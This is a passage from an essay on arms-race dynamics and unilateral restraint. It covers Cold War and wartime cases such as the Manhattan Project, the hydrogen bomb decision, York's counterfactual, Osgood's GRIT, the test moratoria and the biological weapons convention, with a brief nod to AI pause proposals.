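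Even a purely defensive measure has an uncertain effect on an arms race. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, consider a country whose new defences make each of its rival's weapons 10% less effective. The rival now gets less for its money, which is a reason to attempt less, but it also needs more weapons for whatever it still attempts. If it reduces its aims by about 10%, the two effects cancel out and it builds as many weapons as before. It builds more if it reduces its aims by only 5%, and fewer if it reduces them by 15%.

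Jervis thinks that Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914 well. Leaders who expected short wars couldn't risk waiting for clear evidence of what their neighbours were doing, so they reacted sharply to every increase in arms. This suggests that k tends to be high when attack has the advantage. Holding back is also most dangerous then. A country that cuts to zero in the first race brings its rival down to 10, but 10 against nothing may be enough for a conquest. Where defence is strong, a country can safely hold fewer arms than its rival, but the rival also has less reason to react to the country's arms.

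### Gestures that a rival can believe

The equations leave out the possibility that restraint changes what a rival believes. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has studied how states earn trust through costly signals, which are actions that a trustworthy state is willing to take but that would harm an untrustworthy one too much to be worth faking.

The payoffs from the earlier games show what such a signal requires. Suppose country A has the payoffs of the stag hunt, so it gets 0 if neither side builds and −1 if both do. B is willing to hold back too, but it can't tell whether A is instead an exploiter with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, which would get +1 by building alone. Without a gesture, both sides build and A gets −1 whichever kind of country it is. If a gesture persuades B to hold back, a peaceful A gets 0, a gain of 1, but an exploiter gets +1, a gain of 2.

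The exploiter has more to gain from being believed. A gesture that makes both kinds of country lose the same amount can't show which kind a country is, because any loss large enough to deter the exploiter would also deter the peaceful country. To work, the gesture has to make an exploiter lose more than 2 and a peaceful country less than 1. Giving up weapons that are useful mainly for conquest might do this, because a country that never planned a conquest doesn't lose much. Such a gesture is much harder to find if offensive and defensive weapons look alike.

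B may also not respond to the peaceful country's gesture. If the gesture lowers the country's payoff by 0.5, it ends up with −0.5 when B responds and −1.5 when B doesn't, compared with −1 for doing nothing. The gesture is worthwhile only if the chance of a response is above 50%. A gesture that lowers the payoff by 0.1 would be worthwhile at any chance above 10%, but an exploiter might easily make one that small. A useful gesture therefore has to involve a sacrifice large enough for B to believe it but small enough for the country to survive if B doesn't respond.

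Jervis suggests several ways to make this easier. Countries can divide one large bargain into many small ones, so that neither loses much if the other cheats and each can see what the other did before going further. A country can also make its rival less vulnerable, since a rival that is harder to destroy has less to fear from cooperating. Around 1960, some American analysts argued on these grounds that the United States would benefit if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened shelters. And a state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait because it was an island, but Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor had shown itself.

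Downs and Rocke use the term tacit bargaining for attempts to change another state's policy through actions rather than diplomatic exchanges. They cite a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin that the United States temporarily put half its nuclear forces out of action. It would send half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, pile 20 metres of earth over half its missile silos and put half its bombers into storage. It would then invite the Soviet Union to do the same within six weeks, and make the arrangement permanent if it did. The gesture would have been large and highly visible, but the Americans could have dug out the silos again if the Soviet Union did not follow. In the meantime, the other half of their very large arsenal would probably have been enough to deter an attack.

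Downs and Rocke simulated an arms race to see how gestures of different sizes would fare. Some simulated rivals copied the other side's last move, some kept building regardless, and some were cautious, moving halfway towards a cut when they saw one. If both sides were adding 10 units a turn and one stopped, a cautious rival would add 5 on its next turn. An observer who expected full reciprocity might mistake this for a refusal, even though the gesture had worked. The simulation also included some bias, and Downs and Rocke remark that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible.

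Downs, Rocke and Siverson list other ways such signals can fail. A state may misrepresent what it is doing, its rival may have poor intelligence or misinterpret what it sees, and leaders may not fully control the people who carry out their policy.

Even under these conditions, what rivals say to each other can carry some information, although anyone can claim to be peaceful. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström describe three kinds of rival: a very tough one, a "normal" one that arms only if it is almost sure that the other side will, and a fairly tough one that wants to do whatever the other side does. The fairly tough rival most wants to find out what the other side will do, while the other two mainly want to make the other side less likely to arm. Because their aims differ, what they choose to say can help reveal which kind they are. But the model also always has outcomes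 in which both sides ignore everything the other says.

### Did the superpowers react to each other?

The Cold War should be the best test of these ideas, and in the 1960s and 1970s many American arms controllers thought it clearly confirmed the spiral model. They believed that American planners always overestimated what the Soviet Union would build and armed against the exaggerated threat, which forced the Soviet Union to respond.

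Wohlstetter checked whether the United States had in fact overestimated Soviet forces. In the defence secretary's annual statements from 1962 to 1972, he found 51 long-range predictions of how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would have. The middle of the predicted range was too high in only 2 of the 51 cases, and even the top of the range reached the true figure in only 9. For intercontinental missiles, the actual increase averaged three times the middle prediction. He also pointed out that American spending on strategic forces had fallen since a high plateau between 1956 and 1961, which did not fit the idea of an accelerating race.

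He acknowledged one famous overestimate, the "missile gap" around 1960, when Americans expected the Soviet Union to deploy intercontinental missiles much faster than it did. But in those same years they underestimated how many shorter-range missiles it would aim at Europe. He thought officials sometimes guess too high and sometimes too low, and that neither mistake necessarily leads to bigger budgets.

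This is strong evidence against the claim that Americans always overestimated Soviet forces, but much weaker evidence that the two sides didn't react to each other. If the Soviet build-up of the late 1960s was partly a response to the large American build-up earlier in the decade, American officials who failed to expect that response would have underestimated Soviet forces, as Wohlstetter found they did. He didn't deny that there was some interaction, and quoted with approval the description of it as "muffled, lagged and very complex."

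According to the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, Wohlstetter's articles started an argument that influenced American policy for decades. His main opponent was Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, who compared the superpowers to apes on a treadmill and urged the United States to try getting off first. Another critic, writing in The New York Review of Books, rejected Wohlstetter's facts as well. This critic argued that Soviet forces had rarely exceeded the worst case in American intelligence estimates over twenty years, and that the real problem was officials treating the worst case as the likely one. This is hard to reconcile with Wohlstetter's figures for the years they both cover, because he says the top of the defence secretary's range was higher than anything in the intelligence estimates. Wohlstetter's count seems the better evidence for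 those years.

Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed with Wohlstetter that the phrase "arms race" misleads as much as it informs. But he also described each superpower as "almost desperately attentive" to the other's weapons programmes, which would be odd if neither influenced what the other built. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), which published Gray's paper, has since criticised what it calls the "action-reaction" narrative in a new study. The institute objects that people use this narrative to blame the United States for its opponents' weapons, so its study is as much a part of the policy dispute as a test of the theory.

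The best-known summary of the sceptical view is a remark by Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary. An American official who had worked on nuclear policy repeated it in an interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* as "When we built, they built. When we cut, they built even more." This wording implies that American restraint made things worse, whereas in the more familiar version the Soviets built in either case, so restraint had no effect on them and r0 equals r1. Figures in the interview support the stronger wording, with the United States stopping at 1,000 intercontinental missiles and about 40 missile submarines while the Soviet Union went on to 1,600 and 62.

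Even if these numbers are right, they don't show that the Soviet Union was indifferent to what the United States did, because a country that is behind will keep building for some time after its rival stops. Take the race driven mostly by fear, and suppose A has 20 units and B has 5. B's arms are growing at a rate of 15 (half of A's 20, minus B's 5, plus 10). If A cuts to 16, B's arms keep growing, but at a rate of 13. An official in A could truthfully say that A cut and B kept building, but the cut has slowed B down, and B will eventually stop at 18 instead of 20.

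Catching up doesn't explain why the Soviet Union went so far past the American number of launchers. One reason may be that launchers were a poor measure, since the United States had more bombers and was putting several warheads on each missile. Another may be pressure from inside the Soviet system. The study based on *Interviews and Discussions with Cold-War Era Planners and Analysts*, a collection of testimony from Soviet and American strategic planners, concluded that the Soviet arms industry drove the growth in numbers more than the military command did. In Richardson's terms, this would mean a large g that American restraint could do little to reduce. However, the witnesses were recalling events many years later, and military men may prefer to blame industry for an expensive build-up.

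Whether arms races cause wars is a separate dispute, and the evidence on it is no clearer. Wohlstetter said he knew of no convincing account of how rising arms spending would lead to war. Downs, Rocke and Siverson mention statistical research by Michael Wallace that found a very close connection between arms races and war, and a later analysis that cast serious doubt on that finding. They also cite a list of eight races that did not end in war, including a naval race between Britain and France from 1840 to 1866.

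We can't tell from any of this evidence what the Soviet Union would have built if the United States had held back much further. Levelling off at 1,000 missiles was mild restraint, and a rival could reasonably have seen it as none at all. Better evidence would come from cases where one side publicly gave something up, or stopped testing, and the other could choose whether to follow.

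## Should the United States have held back from the atomic and hydrogen bombs?

Twice between 1942 and 1950, American leaders decided to build a new kind of bomb largely because they expected a rival to build one. Captured German papers showed that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Much later, Soviet archives showed that the Soviet Union had been studying the hydrogen bomb, but that its leaders ordered scientists to build one only after President Truman had announced the American programme.

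### Racing a rival who wasn't racing

The American-led Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb, began out of fear that Nazi Germany would build one first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the Americans expected to have any. Compton had no intelligence about German work, but assumed that German physicists were as capable as American ones and had perhaps started sooner.

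He was right about what the Germans knew, but they didn't act on it as he expected. They considered the same possibilities at about the same time and decided against a large effort. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* gives the historian Mark Walker's explanation that Nazi officials and German scientists expected to win the war quickly and didn't think anyone could develop a nuclear weapon in time to use it. Walker found no conspiracy among the scientists to keep the bomb from Hitler.

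The Allies learned this slowly. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no progress, since there was no sign of the factories it would need. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he refused to rely on this while anyone was still reporting that Germany had enough raw material. In November 1944 an intelligence mission called Alsos followed the army into Strasbourg. HistoryNet recounts that the physicist Samuel Goudsmit found a large collection of papers there, including correspondence with Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear scientist. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and wasn't likely to get one soon. Groves still seems to have had some doubts until Allied troops captured the German scientists and their materials the following spring.

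Hardly anyone at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, asked whether to stop. CERN Courier finds this remarkable because Germany was close to defeat and everyone knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, was the exception. He had joined to deter Hitler from using such a weapon. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that his doubts began in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though the historian Barton Bernstein has questioned the accuracy of this memory. According to The New York Review of Books, Rotblat left because James Chadwick, the senior British scientist, told him that Germany had no large bomb project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

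Colleagues who shared Rotblat's original motive most often told him they were staying out of curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists were content to let someone else decide how their work was used. His departure couldn't influence them much, because security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons. Glover hopes that a refusal might change how colleagues see their work, but this depends on their hearing about it.

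A simple calculation shows how someone could consistently join in 1942 and leave in 1944. Take Case A from earlier, where it is worth −10 if both sides have the weapon and −15 if only the rival does. Suppose that an American monopoly is worth only −1, as a refugee from Hitler might well have thought. Let r be the chance that Germany builds a bomb, whatever the Americans do:

- value of building = −10r − 1(1 − r)
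- value of abstaining = −15r

Building is better than abstaining if r is above one-sixth. An estimate that high would have been reasonable in 1942, when the Allies knew little about German work on the bomb. By December 1944, r was close to zero, so building was worth −1 and abstaining 0. If a monopoly is worth −8, as in the original Case A, starting would have been justified only if r was above 62%.

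So the decision to start was defensible even though the estimate behind it was wrong. The decision to continue needed another justification, and people argued that the bomb would shorten the war with Japan or give the United States an advantage over the Soviet Union. If either claim was true, an American monopoly might have a positive value and r would no longer matter. But the fear of a German bomb supported neither claim, so they had to be defended separately. Makhijani reports that officials had discussed and apparently rejected Germany as the first target as early as May 1943, without the scientists' knowledge.

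Compton inferred what Germany would do from what it could do, and he expected its leaders to make the decision he wanted his own to make. That mistake is easy to make about any rival. Groves then set a standard of proof that intelligence could hardly meet during the war. Someone who demands certainty before slowing down will almost always keep going, because failing to find a rival's programme doesn't prove that there isn't one.

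Allied work on the atomic bomb encouraged the Soviet Union to pursue its own, even though the work was not aimed at the Soviets. A decision rule that considers only one rival leaves out effects like this. Soviet intelligence obtained the British report that judged an atomic bomb feasible, along with information about a German project. According to the New York Review of Books, this led Stalin to think seriously about resuming nuclear research in 1942, even as the German army advanced into his country, and he eventually decided to go ahead.

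### The advisers who said no

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Houghton, in a dissertation on wartime scientific intelligence, writes that this was almost four years earlier than American national security experts expected. The same intelligence system had judged the German programme correctly in 1944. Yet the physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American nuclear weapons laboratories, notes that most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years. The Soviets took four years and six weeks from the first American test. York (1975) writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that many officials had forgotten this forecast or never heard it, and that the shock made them look for a dramatic response.

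One proposal was the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to ignite the fusion of light nuclei, and its designers can make the explosion larger by adding fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), whether to pursue it. The committee met under J. Robert Oppenheimer on 29 and 30 October, and none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme.

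They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, with an explosive effect some hundreds of times that of existing bombs. The choice they offered was whether to add such weapons to a large fission arsenal. In the same report, they recommended more atomic weapons for the battlefield, studies of how to produce more fissile material, and work on "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion to make fission more efficient.

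The members disagreed about what kind of promise to make. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, signed a majority annex recommending an unqualified commitment not to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage, because a bomb with no limit on its size might become "a weapon of genocide". They answered the objection that the Soviets might build it anyway by arguing that an American programme wouldn't deter the Soviets from trying, and that the existing American stockpile could retaliate about as effectively if the Soviets used such a bomb. They also saw a chance to limit "the totality of war" by example.

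The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wrote a separate annex that condemned the Super more strongly but made the decision depend more on the Soviet Union. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to say publicly that it would be wrong to begin developing it, and at the same time to invite other nations to pledge not to. According to the main report, they wanted the American commitment to be conditional on the Soviet reply. Fermi and Rabi thought that such a pledge would not need inspectors because the United States could probably detect a test. They too thought the existing stockpile would be enough to retaliate if another country broke the pledge.

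The majority argued for unilateral restraint on grounds that would hold even if the Soviets were certain to build after the United States held back (r0 = 100% in the decision rule). Fermi and Rabi proposed trying to lower r0 by seeking mutual restraint, but their argument did not depend on success. Neither annex contained a forecast that Moscow would follow the American example.

The majority annex was more absolute than Oppenheimer later described it. At his 1954 security hearing, a lawyer read him its statement that a super bomb "should never be produced". In the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he agreed that the annex had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort, but said the committee had told the commission that its opposition couldn't be unqualified and permanent.

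### The case for going ahead

Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned longest for the Super, had told Fermi in 1945 that if the weapon was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it". He thought people could only delay it by some years. After the Soviet test he found influential allies, including the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, Senator Brien McMahon, and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission. Most of the other commissioners favoured restraint, so Strauss bypassed them. Air Force Magazine (2015) recounts that he met the executive secretary of the National Security Council, which led to Truman first learning of the weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff learned of it a week later and came to support its development, because they thought the United States couldn't accept a Soviet monopoly.

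According to York, advocates of the Super argued that the Soviets would sooner or later succeed in building it, so giving it up would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. They also saw no moral difference between developing this weapon and any other.

The first part of this argument, that the Soviets would build a hydrogen bomb, was correct. But it doesn't follow that a Soviet monopoly lasting a few years would have meant defeat for the United States. That depends on what weapons the United States would still have had and how quickly it could have caught up. The advisers addressed the first question by pointing to the fission stockpile, but said little about the second.

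Truman announced his decision on 31 January 1950, saying only that he had told the commission "to continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The New York Review of Books notes that newspapers understood this as an order to build the hydrogen bomb, and that a secret order for an all-out effort followed in early March.

### York's alternative history

In 1975, soon after the government had declassified most of the advisers' report, York asked what would have happened if Truman had followed it. He started from the actual sequence of tests:

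| Date | Test | Energy released | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | Mike (US) | 10 megatons | First true hydrogen bomb, too heavy for an aircraft |
| November 1952 | King (US) | 0.5 megatons | Very large fission bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Joe 4 (USSR) | 0.4 megatons | Partly fusion |
| 1 March 1954 | Bravo (US) | 15 megatons | Hydrogen bomb suitable for aircraft |
| 22 November 1955 | RDS-37 (USSR) | Megaton range | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb, dropped from an aircraft |

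York dates the last test to 23 November, but a later history based on Soviet records gives the 22nd. Joe 4 is the important entry. Four days before that test, the Soviet premier Georgy Malenkov announced that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb, as Advance's *The Bomb of a Future Dissident* recounts. Joe 4 had a different design from Mike, and its designers couldn't raise its energy much further. York therefore measured the real gap from Mike to November 1955, about three years. Many people later took Joe 4 as proof that the Soviets had been less than ten months behind, which makes any American delay look reckless. *Soviet Thermonuclear Development*, a note publishing Soviet test data, supports York about Joe 4, and *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) also rejects the ten-month figure.

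York then assumed that the United States gave up the Super in 1950 but continued to improve its fission bombs, and that the Soviets ignored this restraint. His reconstruction goes as follows:

1. The United States still tests King by November 1952, and perhaps earlier, because it doesn't have to wait for Mike.
2. The Soviets test Joe 4 in August 1953. It is no more powerful than King, so they have caught up in the size of a single bomb but haven't overtaken.
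3. The United States immediately detects that Joe 4 was partly a fusion explosion and starts a crash programme.
4. If that programme takes as long as the real one did, an American hydrogen bomb explodes in April 1956. York thought that September 1955 was possible, since by 1953 the scientists would have had more theory, results from boosted bombs and much better computers.

The outcome then depends on when the Soviets make their own breakthrough. In York's worst plausible case, they make it when they actually did. In the case he thought most probable, they take much longer because they haven't seen the Mike test and don't know that a much better design exists.

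| | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In the worst case, the Soviets would have been ahead by at most about five months. York didn't think this would have mattered, because a country usually needs several years to get from a successful test to a large number of usable weapons. The United States could produce more of them than the Soviets could. In 1955 it also had about 3,000 nuclear weapons, compared with about 200 for the Soviets, and its bases were much closer to Soviet territory than Soviet bases were to the United States.

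Restraint might have delayed hydrogen bombs until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and both were more interested in arms limitation than their predecessors. York put the chance of a good result at much less than even, but thought it worth a small risk. This is similar to Parfit's flat valley, where a person who can lose little by acting alone should try even if others probably won't follow. With a one-in-ten chance of success, for example, restraint would be worthwhile if the loss from failure were less than a ninth of the gain from success.

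### What Sakharov thought Stalin would do

Andrei Sakharov, who did more than almost anyone to create the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, thought American critics had treated Teller unfairly. In a passage reproduced by EncycloSearch, he wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen any American decision to give up the bomb, temporarily or permanently, as either a clever trick or stupidity. In either case, they would "avoid the trap and immediately take advantage of the enemy's stupidity".

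Sakharov knew the Soviet weapons system from inside, and he had no wish to flatter American hawks, since he disagreed strongly with Teller about atmospheric testing and missile defence. But he was a physicist in his twenties when Truman made his decision, and he wasn't present when Stalin's inner circle discussed what the Americans were doing, so his statement is an informed guess about a choice Soviet leaders never faced.

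The Soviet archives complicate this argument. German Goncharov, a physicist who had worked on the 1955 bomb, used them to reconstruct the programme. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (Goncharov, 1996) shows that Soviet interest long preceded Truman's announcement. Intelligence about American ideas began to arrive in 1945, and a small group of theorists started work in 1946. One important source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos. He had attended the secret conference in April 1946 that reviewed the wartime work on the Super (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990). In March 1948 he gave a Soviet agent a detailed description of an American design. Three months later the Soviet government ordered a formal study of whether such a bomb was feasible, and in the autumn Sakharov thought of the design that became Joe 4.

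This was still only a study. Recommendations for further work were ready by June 1949, but Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who supervised the nuclear programme, made no new decisions on them until Truman's announcement. Goncharov (1996) reports in *The Race Accelerates* that the committee in charge met to discuss the hydrogen bomb within four days of the announcement. On 26 February 1950 the Soviet government ordered scientists to build one.

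The timing suggests that the American decision caused or at least hastened the Soviet one, but it doesn't prove that Stalin would otherwise have waited indefinitely. The Soviets had tested their first atomic bomb only five months earlier, which left their laboratories freer for new work, and they already had a promising design. The archives show that Moscow was paying close attention and that r1 in the decision rule was high, but they contain no direct evidence about r0.

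The Soviet reaction to Fuchs's documents suggests that an American renunciation would have been hard to believe. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* reports that when the documents arrived in 1948, Soviet leaders took them as proof of an intensive American effort and strengthened their own project in response. But American work on the Super had never had a very high priority. If Soviet leaders could mistake a modest research effort for a major programme, they might also have thought that the advisers' boosted bombs, which used fusion too, were cover for a secret Super. This supports Sakharov's prediction of distrust, but it also shows rivals reacting to what they feared, as in Jervis's spiral model, rather than only exploiting weakness.

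Soviet scientists had motives besides fear. In July 1950 the scientific council of their weapons laboratory judged that a fission bomb that could reach several hundred kilotons was fully competitive with Sakharov's hydrogen bomb design. But the council decided that it couldn't replace the hydrogen bomb, partly because a hydrogen bomb would show that Soviet scientists had harnessed the energy of light elements. American restraint would have done little to weaken that motive.

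### Which of York's premises survive

Sakharov's objection weakens York's argument less than it may seem to, because York's worst case already assumes that the Soviets ignore American restraint. Sakharov's prediction makes it less likely that an American example would have led Moscow to stop, but York thought the chance of that was much less than even.

The archives give little reason to think the Soviets could have gone faster, which would be a stronger objection. The order of February 1950 called for a test of a small version of Sakharov's design in June 1952, but the test came fourteen months late despite support from the highest level. The scientists seem to have been held up by physics problems that more enthusiasm in the Kremlin couldn't have solved.

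York's estimate that the Soviets would have needed until 1957 or 1958 is less secure. He was right that American tests helped by showing that a better design existed, though Goncharov gives Bravo a larger role than Mike. After Mike, Beria ordered more effort on Sakharov's existing design. News of Bravo in March 1954 convinced the scientists that an effective design existed, and within weeks they realized that radiation from a fission bomb could compress a separate fusion charge. But some of them had been looking for a two-stage bomb since before Mike. In January 1954, six weeks before Bravo, Sakharov and his colleague Yakov Zel'dovich sketched a fission bomb and a fusion charge inside one casing. They noted that more than half of the energy would at first be radiation, but did not see that they could use it. Without Bravo they might have needed several more years, or only several more months,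 so York's worst plausible case deserves more weight than he gave it.

York also assumed that the United States would have had more than two years' warning, which depended on the Soviets' choice to build and test an intermediate design, a step the Americans skipped. If the Soviets had skipped it too and tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, an American programme that began only then and took as long as the real one would have succeeded in mid-1958. Only the Soviets would have had the weapon for more than two and a half years. But skipping the intermediate design would probably have slowed the Soviet programme. Goncharov credits work on that design with providing the fusion fuel and the methods of calculation that the later bomb required.

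It is also uncertain how quickly the Americans would have caught up. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the crucial idea in 1951, during the final calculations for a fusion experiment that the government had added to its test plans in response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. A programme that began in 1953 might not have produced the idea on schedule.

If both of these assumptions failed, York's case would rest on its strongest premise, the American fission stockpile. It was fifteen times the size of the Soviet one, with bombs of up to half a megaton, and could have inflicted terrible damage in reply to any attack. The advocates could still answer that a Soviet monopoly might impress allies and enemies whether or not it made military sense, as the Soviet laboratory's interest in demonstrating its powers suggests. A period of diplomatic embarrassment would have done real harm,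 but much less than the surrender they had warned about.

The archives strengthen the case for Fermi and Rabi's version more than for the majority's. Beria was still holding off on new decisions when Truman announced the American programme, so Truman had time to ask Moscow for a mutual pledge before either government committed itself to building a hydrogen bomb, but he did not ask. Stalin might have refused, or signed and carried on in secret. But as the advisers had explained, nobody could be confident that a hydrogen bomb would work without testing one, and the United States could probably have detected a test.

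## What happened when states gave up weapons or tests first?

The United States never made Stalin an offer to forgo the hydrogen bomb. Over the next forty years, however, several governments gave up a weapon or stopped testing before their rivals had agreed to do the same. Some rivals followed within days, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States gave up its own.

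### Osgood's plan for going first

The best-known plan for unilateral steps came from Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois. He described it in a monograph, Osgood (1960), *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction*, and in a 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called the method GRIT, after the initials of the monograph's title, and thought of it as an arms race in reverse. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk in which he said that every move in the Cold War produced a matching military reaction. He found this hopeful because governments so ready to respond to a threat might also respond to a concession.

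Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprints the rules from the book. A state should publicly announce each step in advance, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the other side to reply in some form. It should take the step whether or not the other side replies, and continue the policy for a considerable time, even if there is trouble elsewhere. The early steps should carry little risk, and later ones can carry more if the opponent reciprocates. The steps should range widely, from science and trade to disarmament. The state keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate throughout, so that no single step can lead to disaster.

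Each step is therefore unconditional, but the series as a whole isn't. Osgood's plan is a form of the tacit bargaining described earlier, and some AI proposals likewise call for pausing first and negotiating afterwards. Bidgood notes that by 1980 Osgood had expanded his list to ten conditions and put much more emphasis on protecting a state whose opponent takes advantage of it.

Bidgood also cites Wheeler's objection that nothing in the method ensures that a rival which has behaved well over small things will do so over large ones, and that the temptation to cheat grows as the stakes rise. In *Unilateral Initiatives*, Horowitz thought that years of Cold War had hardened hostility into national policy, and he saw little evidence that officials under stress would respond rationally to a rational gesture. He also expected resistance at home from workers whose jobs depended on making weapons.

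### The test moratorium and the test ban

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and asked the other nuclear powers to stop too. It had finished its largest series of tests only days before, so it lost little at first by stopping. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a system for detecting tests was feasible. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year once talks on a ban began.

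Meanwhile, the Soviet Union resumed testing. According to Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop*, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations said that the country would keep testing until it had roughly matched the American and British tests for 1958. By early November, all three powers had stopped.

States that stopped testing gave up the chance to prove new designs. A report by the American government's Ad Hoc Working Group on the Technical Feasibility of a Cessation of Nuclear Testing (March 1958) included a CIA study of how a moratorium would affect Soviet weapons, and a study by the physicist Hans Bethe and the future defence secretary Harold Brown on hidden underground tests. The National Security Archive (2003) describes continuing pressure on Eisenhower and Kennedy to resume testing so that the laboratories could develop small battlefield weapons.

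No inspectors checked that anyone was complying. A nuclear explosion in the air leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect, but a small one underground can be mistaken for an earthquake. The negotiators couldn't agree on how to tell the difference. In August 1960, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections, while the United States suggested twenty, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* attributes the Soviet reluctance to fear that inspectors would discover how few deliverable weapons the country had. Some American officials worried that the Soviets were already testing in secret but had no proof, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

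On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming nuclear tests. It set off more than fifty explosions in about two months, including the largest in history, at around 50 megatons. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so preparations must have begun while the talks were still going on. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, after three Soviet tests, and the first took place ten days later. American tests in the air had to wait until the following April because the United States had let its preparations lapse. From June 1960 until early 1961, the budget for the Nevada test site paid only for research on detecting underground explosions, not for readiness to test.

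The United States did lose something by going along with an unpoliced moratorium on nuclear testing, though not much. Its stockpile was still several times the size of the Soviet one, and the White House (1961) said the president was "entirely confident" in its size. It is less clear than Americans usually assumed that the Soviets broke a promise by resuming tests. Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume, promising only to give notice, and its ally France began testing in 1960.

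Still, the affair made officials in Washington distrust informal moratoria. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed another uncontrolled moratorium in a letter listed in the Office of the Historian's *October 1961*. In January 1963 Kennedy postponed some underground tests during talks, but said he had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium" (Kennedy 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*).

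In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Clinton St. Quarterly reports that within five days Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days, the American and Soviet governments had agreed to install a hotline between them. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space.

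This episode resembles Osgood's plan more closely than any other, and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni later named it the Kennedy experiment. It probably wasn't a deliberate trial of GRIT. Bidgood found copies of Osgood's book listed in Kennedy's papers, but one was a gift from a man in Ann Arbor. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said long afterwards that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that the president had planned nothing beyond the speech.

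The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little. Both had completed large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, and both could keep testing underground, where they conducted hundreds more explosions. Missiles were also making their bombers less important. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests, so the negotiators did not have to solve the problem of verifying a ban on them. The main gain was to public health, because the treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although the National Security Archive (2013) reports that underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas across borders.

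The exchange of gestures had stalled by autumn 1963. Etzioni thought this was because it had succeeded too well. The Soviets had started offering steps that Washington would have had to match, while West Germany objected and an American election approached. This only partly fits Wheeler's objection. Neither side cheated that year, but both stopped when the next steps would have involved things they valued more.

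### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He extended the decision to toxins three months later. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years without waiting for the Soviet Union to act.

American officials had decided that biological weapons were of little use to them. Germs take days to work, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops. The United States could already destroy any enemy with nuclear weapons. It also had a reason to want biological weapons to disappear everywhere, because they might be cheap enough for poor countries and each American advance would show others that they worked.

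The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, prohibited states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and, at about the same time, set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons. The Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of it was in closed cities, which *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes as missing from most maps and off-limits to ordinary Soviet citizens.

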